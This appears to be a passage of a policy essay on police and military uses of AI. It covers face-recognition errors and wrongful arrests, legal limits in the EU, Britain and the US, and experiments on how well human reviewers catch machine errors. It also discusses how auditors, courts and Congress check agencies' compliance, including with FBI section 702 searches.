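Researchers from the University of Essex observed the London trials. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts as unconvincing and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and the system was wrong about 14 of them. The later figures come from the Metropolitan Police itself, which scanned just over three million faces and made 962 arrests. Better software and a stricter threshold for alerts each explain part of the improvement. A stricter threshold also misses more wanted people, and nobody knows how many walked past the cameras.

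Eight of the ten people in the false London alerts were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove the system is biased, but tests of other software give reason for concern. The National Physical Laboratory also examined the program British police use to search custody photographs. At one of its lower settings, it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. An average would hide that difference, so a rule has to limit errors for each group separately.

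### From a match to an arrest

A false alert in London usually delayed someone for a few minutes while an officer checked their identity. American police more often use face recognition after a crime, to identify someone in a photograph, and a mistake then can put the wrong person in jail.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched his driving-licence photograph with a blurry image from the shop's cameras. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The contractor's choice was not separate evidence, because the software had searched for faces like the thief's and anyone comparing the photographs was likely to choose the same man.

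The same thing can happen with a real eyewitness. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face match and an identification by the victim. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location put him miles away. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches, most of them of Black people. Police had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because American police don't publish how many searches they run, and the cases became known largely because the people arrested sued or spoke to reporters.

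Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bars the city's police from arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The line-up restriction is essential because officers could otherwise add a line-up and say they had more than a match.

ICE uses face recognition in a harder setting, on people in the street who may not be in its records. In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago said that agents had used the Mobile Fortify app more than 100,000 times. The news site 404 Media reported that month that agents in Oregon had scanned one detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong.

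The size of the database makes such errors more likely. If the software made one false match in every ten billion comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images for someone who isn't among them would still produce a false match about one time in nine. The real rate may be higher or lower, and ICE has not published one.

ICE also has tools that combine records. According to 404 Media, a Palantir program called ELITE shows agents a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. The addresses come partly from the federal health department. In September 2025, ICE bought access to a tool that searches the movements of hundreds of millions of phones. These programs help agents find people who are in the country unlawfully, which is the agency's job. They also hold data on many people who gave an address to get medical care, and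 a ban on arrests based on a face match would not protect them.

### Limits in Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025. It makes three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

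Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete everything if they don't get it. They may not make a decision that harms someone solely because of a match.

The Act is looser on searches of recorded video, which it treats as high-risk rather than banned. Police can ask for approval up to 48 hours after starting such a search, and need none for the first attempt to identify a suspect. They must link the search to a specific offence, so they may not simply record a march and identify everyone in it. These rules do not apply when an agency acts only for national security.

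Britain has no law specifically on live face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces responded by writing detailed policies, and the government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025. London's watchlists often contain more than 10,000 people, some wanted for fairly minor offences. A French or German force could not lawfully run the same operation, because it would have to name a serious crime and get approval for each use. Some of the 962 arrests would not have happened under the European rule, which is a drawback of adopting it.

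China's rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, restrict companies but let the authorities install cameras in public places for "public security". The police face few limits, as in Xinjiang.

### Screening a whole country

Some officials would like software to find dangerous people before they act. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning an attack, and a program that reads everyone's joined records detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The share of flags that are right is

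2,970 / (2,970 + 299,997) ≈ 0.98%.

More than 99% of the people flagged are innocent. If an officer spent ten hours on each flag, the work would occupy about 1,700 officers for a year.

Supporters could reply that the program is still useful because it narrows the search a thousandfold, which police would welcome in almost any other investigation. About one in 100 of the people flagged is a plotter, compared with one in 100,000 before the screening.

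An officer can clear up a false face match in a minute by checking an identity card, but no card can prove that someone isn't planning an attack. Officers would therefore have to investigate about 300,000 innocent people, some of whom might stay on a list for years. Adding a second program would not help much because, unlike a satellite and a radar, the two would use the same records and probably be wrong about the same people. The assumed error rates are also far too optimistic. There have been too few real plotters to train such a program on or to measure how many it misses.

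### Which rule fits which use

Police have good reasons to want some of these tools. London's arrests included people wanted for rape and other violent crimes. In 2018, after a man killed five people at a newspaper office in Maryland and refused to give his name, police identified him by searching a database of photographs. They were identifying one man already in custody, not scanning a crowd, so the base-rate problem hardly arose.

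Searches for missing people are another promising use, although the evidence is mixed. Indian officials reported in 2018 that Delhi's police had matched nearly 3,000 missing children with photographs from care homes in four days. A year later, the responsible ministry told a court that the system was less than 1% accurate. Even an inaccurate system can help if staff check each match with the family before acting on it.

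Technology can also narrow a search. Without Google's records, police in Virginia might have questioned everyone who lived or worked near the bank, but with the warrant they obtained three names. The U.S. Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often such warrants work, but police evidently valued them, since Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

| Use | Rule that fits | Why |
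|---|---|---|
| Finding out where a phone has been | A warrant, including for purchased data | The data is accurate and intimate, so fewer errors would not protect anyone |
| Scanning a crowd for wanted people | Outside approval, a limit on errors for each group, and a cap on the length of the list | A million faces can produce 1,000 false alerts or fewer than 20 |
| Naming a suspect from a photograph | No arrest from a match alone, or from a line-up based on it | Both Williams cases |
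| Looking for a missing child | A limit on errors, and a check with the family | A false match does little harm if someone checks it |
| Scoring everyone for future crimes | A ban | Over 99% of flags are wrong, and innocent people can't easily clear themselves |
| Listing the people at a lawful protest | A ban | The better the software works, the more it frightens people away |

The warrant rule is hardest to write for joined records, because a warrant normally names a person or a place, and a search of joined records starts with everybody. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion in *Chatrie* suggests an answer. She objected that Google and the police had narrowed the list of phones between themselves, with no judge supervising the steps. A statute could require an agency to get a judge's approval for its question before running the search, and again before learning any names. The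 clause might read: "No agency may use an automated system to search or combine records about more than 1,000 people in the United States whom it does not individually suspect, however it obtained the records, unless a judge has approved the question and each release of names." The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but a fixed number avoids an argument about what "mass" means.

Such a clause would also cover the tax office, which compares everyone's returns with their employers' records, and the agencies that check benefit claims for fraud. These programmes are old and mostly uncontroversial. The clause could exempt an agency that analyses records for the purpose it collected them for, but still apply once another agency asks for those records. ICE would then need a judge's approval to search health-department addresses, but the health department could keep using them to run its own programmes.

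## Checking that human review works

Most rules on military and police AI depend on a person to approve the strike, confirm the face match or read the warning before anything happens. These rules protect people only if the reviewer often notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure how often reviewers notice errors, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that they have mostly used artificial tasks.

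### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a building that the software has mislabelled, or may fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even though the evidence favours following it. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this mistake when they disregarded their computers' correct data on the Iranian airliner.

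The same pressures can lead a reviewer either to defer to the machine or to disregard it. A reviewer with seconds to decide can't look for other evidence, so relies on the machine's answer or a first impression. A heavy workload makes reviewers less attentive, especially when the machine is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. But a reviewer who has dealt with dozens of false alarms may start to dismiss every alarm.

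A score without reasons gives reviewers nothing to check, so some accept it and others ignore it. Fluent text can also mislead them. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative.

Concern about blame can also make people either more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to feel less guilty if things go wrong. But people usually blame a harmful act more than a harmful failure to act, so an officer who would have to answer for dead civilians may refuse to strike on a machine's recommendation.

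### Experiments with soldiers and the public

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

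People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. If experience causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make reviewers rely on AI more. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants got 2.65 of 5 practice questions right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

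Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

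The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, which suggests that telling reviewers about a system's test record helps only if they have learned to use that information. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it.

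The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The study's design may also make automation bias look rarer than it is in practice. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a user of Maven sees the software's box around a target from the start.

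Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 video clips each, about 20 seconds long, and asked whether to shoot a person who appeared near friendly troops. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. Any labels were on the screen from the beginning. They made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see whether the person held a gun. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

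Serving personnel may be even more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

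The experiments are good evidence that soldiers don't simply obey a machine. But they compared people's willingness to approve strikes, and someone who refuses more strikes isn't necessarily better at recognising the wrong ones. An experiment also lacks a queue of waiting targets and a commander demanding more, conditions that might explain the 20-second checks reported in Gaza.

### Faces and courtrooms

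Guidelines for American police describe human review of a face match as "arguably the most important" step, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025). *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on this step. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of which showed different people who looked similar enough for a commercial program to match them.

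The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the program's stricter settings. A stricter setting screens out weak resemblances, so the false matches that remain are mostly lookalikes, which also fool people. The volunteers' results varied between the four programs tested, although the programs were about equally accurate. An agency's reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors after it buys a better program or tightens its settings.

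The volunteers didn't know what the program had decided, so their mistakes came from the difficulty of the faces rather than deference to the program. Officers who see the word "match" first might do worse, while trained face examiners would probably do better. The researchers also chose the hardest pairs at each setting.

Professional training doesn't guarantee careful checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer cited court decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out.

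The best test of human review in a real public office took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see a risk score, calculated by a fixed formula from the person's age and criminal history. Across the 1,891 cases they analysed, seeing the score made the judge agree with its recommendation about 6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve accuracy. The judge was still a useful check on the score, since following it automatically would have produced worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have committed a crime if released.

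AI advice can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to the lawsuit. An AI assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

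Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argues that such rules can do harm. His argument runs as follows:

1. Agencies want to use algorithms that are too inaccurate or too inflexible to decide alone.
2. Policies allow this on condition that a person oversees the result.
3. People oversee algorithms badly. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule the algorithm they often do so in the wrong cases.
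4. The condition therefore makes a bad system seem safe without making it safe.
5. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

For the third step, Green cites the London police trials of live face recognition, in which officers judged about three times as many matches credible as were correct. He also cites American judges who overruled recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail.

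The fifth step describes what happened after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief said on television that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The detective had investigated badly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give the detective an unreliable tool.

Later experiments weaken the claim that people defer too much, at least for soldiers. But they don't show that soldiers overrule the software in the right cases, and much of the third step therefore still holds. The judge in Dane County is a partial counterexample. Another comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green acknowledges that staff there who screened reports of child neglect overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

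The successful reviewers in both counties had independent information. The judge heard from lawyers, and the Allegheny staff could look up a family's records, whereas the London officers had little except a face and a photograph. Two or three cases are too few to prove that this explains the reviewers' success, but on this evidence independent information is the most promising thing for a rule to require.

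Green would keep a human in the decision. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, and get public approval. For a targeting system, parts of the justification would have to stay secret, but the agency can still test the oversight. Green is also right that good review can't justify a use that is wrong in itself, such as listing the people at a lawful protest, even if an officer checks every name.

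### Better reviewers or a better system

Suppose a system gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. They catch 20 of the 50 errors and miss 30.

| Change | System errors | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| System errs half as often | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| System errs half as often, but reviewers catch only 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
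| System errs half as often and reviewers catch 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |

In this example, doubling the catch rate helps more than halving the system's error rate. To match the better system, reviewers would have to catch 70% of the original system's errors. In either case, 15 errors remain. The fourth row shows what could happen if the remaining errors are harder to see, as with face matches.

These figures assume that reviewers never overrule a correct answer. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct answers that they wrongly overrule, the number of wrong decisions in *N* cases is

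*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*].

With the original system and a *w* of only 2%, reviewers would wrongly overturn 19 of the 950 correct answers. Adding the 30 errors they missed gives 49 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review. Review might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are worse than those it causes. Wrongly refusing a strike on an empty warehouse does far less harm than wrongly approving one on a school, so an agency should report the two kinds of error separately.

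### Requirements an inspector can check

Inspectors can measure compliance with the requirements below, unlike compliance with a law that demands "meaningful human review". Each requirement would need adjusting to the task.

| Requirement | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, where time allows | How often they then change it, and whether the change was right |
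| Reviewers have enough time | Time spent on each decision, especially the shortest, and cases per shift |
| Reviewers have a source of information that doesn't come from the system | Which sources they opened before deciding |
| Reviewers can refuse without penalty | Quotas, promotions and disciplinary records |
| The agency logs every override | The reason, and what later evidence showed |
| The agency plants known errors among real cases | The share that reviewers catch, and how many correct answers they reject |
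| Reviewers also check a sample of cases that the system did not flag | Errors that the system missed |

Green cites experiments in which recording a first judgement improved decisions. The independent source matters because the system's own explanation can mislead. More detail made the Israeli participants less wary of the software, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust even wrong advice more. A drafter should therefore require evidence the reviewer can check, such as a dated image, not just the system's account of its reasoning.

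The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases known to be wrong in reviewers' training, and the same cases can be used to measure reviewers' performance. Planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, since reviewers could catch obvious fakes and still miss errors that closely resemble correct results.

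An agency also needs to plant enough errors to measure catch rates precisely. If a team catches 8 out of 10, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Few reviewers will see 100 planted errors in a month, so agencies should mostly judge whole teams.

Testing reviewers with planted errors must never trigger a real action. Exercise data caused the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, so nuclear officers should be tested this way only on separate equipment. Targeting staff could be tested in exercises, or with lists they review well before an attack, as long as the software removes each planted error before anyone can act on it.

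Reviewers who refuse need more protection than a sentence saying that they may. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes only a tap, busy reviewers will approve. Allegheny County, for example, required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such records are useful, but rules should also require equally detailed reasons for a sample of approvals and forbid managers from ranking reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

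Override logs are easy to misread. If a system errs in 5% of cases and a review team overrules none of 1,000, the team is almost certainly missing errors. But a high override rate may reflect blanket distrust, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating it as proof of good oversight. An inspector should compare the log with the team's results on planted errors. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* suggests making an officer in each military unit responsible for recording system flaws and users' mistakes, which would help show whether the software or the review is at fault.

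The last requirement in the table deals with errors that reviewers would otherwise never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met their target if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 24 met it if ordinary checks of other cases were added.

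Before adopting a system, an agency could also copy the Dane County trial by randomly choosing which cases come with AI advice and comparing decisions made with and without it. For strikes, it would have to use simulated cases with known answers. If the advice doesn't improve decisions, the agency has little reason to buy the system unless it saves time. If reviewers keep missing most planted errors even with more time and better information, officials should judge the system as if it operated without human review.

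## Waivers, secrecy and checking that agencies comply

Rules that require tests, records and attentive reviewers do little good if an agency can skip them without anyone noticing. American civilian agencies have had binding rules on their own use of AI since March 2024, and their inventories and audits show how such rules work when much of the evidence is public. There is much less evidence about secret programmes. The main exception is the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, which a court and several groups of auditors have examined for years.

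### The rules for civilian agencies

The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include face recognition by law enforcement, tracking vehicles over time in public places and monitoring social media.

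Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train its operators and maintain human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and to appeal, and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

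An agency can lawfully avoid these duties in four ways.

| Way out | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a use on the presumed list isn't high-impact | An official, who notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing | The AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision |
| Run the system as a pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration, with safeguards where practicable |
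| Get a waiver | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the power | Compliance would increase overall risk or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" |
| Use the AI in a national security system | Nobody, because the memorandum doesn't apply | The system meets the legal definition |

Under the exclusion in the last row, the memorandum does not apply to Maven or nuclear command at all. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the safeguards for high-impact AI, but ICE's face-recognition app is covered.

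### What the agencies reported

For 2025, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The totals are a poor guide to growth, since NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it reported more of its research.

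The health department labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses (under 1%) high-impact, compared with 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out* could not establish whether the department had misclassified anything. But a Palantir system that extracts data about children separated from their parents no longer had the risk label it carried in 2024. The department said this was because the system's output isn't a principal basis for decisions.

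FedScoop then asked 28 agencies about the April deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Labor Department and Veterans Affairs said they had complied. The Energy Department had relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, exempting them from the requirements. Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce and Transportation had published no update. The only waiver FedScoop identified as in use was for a document-search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory, which the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact anyway.

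If a rule controls waivers strictly but makes it easier for agencies to decide that a use isn't high-impact, they will relabel many uses and seek few waivers. A chief AI officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact requires a written note, which OMB sees on request, and a public summary, which agencies don't always provide.

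Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the border agency had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its published information about the app's safeguards. ICE had moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. On the positive side, the department raised one airport-security tool to high-impact, and ICE retired a program that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond.

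Agencies can also avoid the high-impact label by citing human review. The department decided that ELITE, the Palantir program that finds addresses for ICE, isn't high-impact because officers check its leads before acting, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The memorandum partly supports her, since it allows a high-impact label "whether there is or is not human oversight". But an agency can still argue that the officer's check, rather than the software, is the principal basis for an arrest.

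Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would also cover ordinary search and translation tools. A drafter could avoid this by applying the test only to a short list of coercive decisions, such as arrest, detention and placement on watch lists.

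Even a complete inventory may reveal little. EconoTimes reports that the GAO, Congress's auditor, found in February that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) accused the department of failing to meet even minimal transparency standards. The entry for ICE's face-recognition app shows how both could be partly right. It confirms that "sufficient monitoring protocols" exist but gives no results, and it states that ICE does not test or evaluate the matching models, which the border agency runs. A better form would have fields for the number of searches, the number of false matches and the date of the last test.

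### What auditors found

Agencies write their own AI inventories, so the best evidence comes from auditors who compare them with other records. Most of these auditors are inspectors general, who work inside an agency but also report to Congress. Nextgov reported that in 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general found the department had left 66 AI uses out of its required reporting, including ICE's face recognition. This count was more reliable than an outsider's estimate because the inspector general could see the department's internal list.

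Later audits found gaps in the safeguards. The tax authority's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help decide which cases staff work on. Two had no impact assessment and four had no records of data testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data, but auditors can't confirm this without records.

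The Agriculture Department missed the April deadline, and 73 of its 82 AI uses lacked the security authorisation that its own rules require. According to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*, the department's inspector general warned that relying on self-reporting creates "a false sense of security". At Veterans Affairs, which had reported the most high-impact uses, clinical staff were using AI chat tools that the department had not treated as high-impact. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the department's AI leaders had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical.

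Inspectors general choose what to audit and may favor programs they suspect have problems, so these cases don't give a government-wide failure rate. The problem predates the current administration. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

European registers have had similar gaps. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022. Two years later its Court of Audit asked central-government bodies what AI they used, and 70 of them reported 433 systems. Only about 5% were in the register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration was largely voluntary, so most of the omissions were legal. But Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in early 2024, and a parliamentary committee counted only 33 entries a year later. Even when publication is compulsory,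 someone evidently needs to check the register against an independent list, such as purchasing records.

### A weapons review that nobody had needed

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", so either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or any that did had received a waiver.

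The first explanation is more likely. The directive's exemptions are broad, and it doesn't cover laboratory work or early experiments. The most advanced programmes were still at that stage. But outsiders can't rule out waivers. When campaigners asked again in early 2023, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

Congress now requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons and notice of waivers. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the defence act of December 2025 also gives Congress some access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. The reports go to committees, and the Pentagon has not published a list of weapons that passed, failed or skipped the review.

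If no reviews have taken place, the rule may be well aimed, officials may be avoiding it, or it may cover almost nothing. To tell which, Congress could require the Pentagon by law to publish how many reviews it started and how many approvals, refusals and waivers it issued each year. These totals would reveal little or nothing about any particular weapon.

### The FBI's searches under section 702

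FBI agents could search for an American's name in messages collected under section 702 only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A special court approved the rules every year, and Justice Department lawyers checked samples of the searches.

For years the FBI broke these rules. A court opinion unsealed in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. Agents looked up 133 people arrested around the time of the George Floyd protests in 2020. An analyst also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to meet the standard.

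In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before its agents read the results of some searches in criminal investigations. By 2023 the FBI had never obtained such an order, although reviewers had found cases that needed one.

Practical changes improved the FBI's compliance with the rules for searching section 702 data. Until 2021 its software included this data in an agent's search unless the agent opted out. The FBI reversed the default, required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and made agents give written reasons. Its internal auditors found that 82% of searches complied before these changes and 96% afterwards. The number of searches also fell steeply.

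| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 2,965,000 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The first figure exaggerates the fall, because well over a million of the searches in 2021 related to a single investigation of foreign hackers. Even a 4% error rate would mean about 2,300 improper searches in 2023. Still, the improvement was real. In 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law, and in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the widespread improper searching had stopped.

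The same report described a filter in one FBI system that let staff pull up messages involving a particular person without recording a search. Those lookups were not covered by the approvals, audits or published totals until Justice Department reviewers learned of the filter in 2024. A language model that summarises messages could also let staff look up a person's messages without recording a search. In 2025 the FBI's director closed the internal audit office that had measured the improvement, moving its work elsewhere in the bureau.

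Rules can therefore work in a classified setting, but here the software change came 13 years after the law passed. Making the rules work also required searchable logs, reviewers from outside the FBI and a court that could refuse its yearly approval, and few military uses of AI have all three.

### Who can check, and who can stop a use

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|
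| Inspectors general | Agency files, including secret ones, though some agency heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Moderate: the president can remove them | None; they recommend |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Weapons, test plans and results | Moderate: it reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Limited: major weapons can't enter full production before it reports |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings, mostly on what agencies tell them | High | Strong, if a majority agrees to cut off money |
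| The special surveillance court | Government filings and reports of violations | High: its judges have life tenure | Strong, within the programmes it approves |
| European data-protection authorities | Police and civilian records, but seldom intelligence files | High | Strong: they can prohibit a use |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they work on | Varies; they may risk their job or prison | None |

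Most of the oversight bodies with the best access have no power to stop what an agency is doing, while the court and the committees depend heavily on what agencies tell them. Data-protection authorities are independent and have real power, but usually not over national security. In 2021, for example, Italy's authority found that a live face-recognition system the police planned to use had no adequate legal basis.

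Oversight offices inside the American government have also become weaker. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget, reported by the Arms Control Association, would come as the Senate committee's draft bill gave it more AI systems to check. Supporters say the cuts remove duplication because the armed services run their own tests, but a service that wants a weapon has less reason to look hard for its faults.

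A statute could make up for some of this by automatically requiring an agency to switch off a system within 30 days of an inspector general reporting that a required test is missing, unless the agency completes the test or gets a waiver. M-25-21 already tells agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, but it leaves enforcement to the agencies themselves.

### Incident repositories

Both 2026 defence bills would create a central record of military AI incidents. The Senate committee's version would include near misses. The House programme, as MeriTalk describes it, would run from development to operation and would require the Pentagon to fix problems as well as record them. A combined bill should keep the Senate's near misses and the House's duty to fix problems. The 2026 defence act already provides for incident reporting, according to ARI, but as part of security standards concerned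 with threats such as tampering and theft, so it might not cover targeting errors that have no such cause.

Suppose a program labels a grain lorry as a rocket launcher, and an analyst rejects the target after watching a second video. Without a repository for such errors, the error goes unrecorded when the analyst moves to the next target. If the analyst records the software version, the lighting, the vehicle type and how the mistake was noticed, an engineer who finds nine similar entries may learn that the program fails when the sun is low. The engineer can then warn every unit that uses the program.

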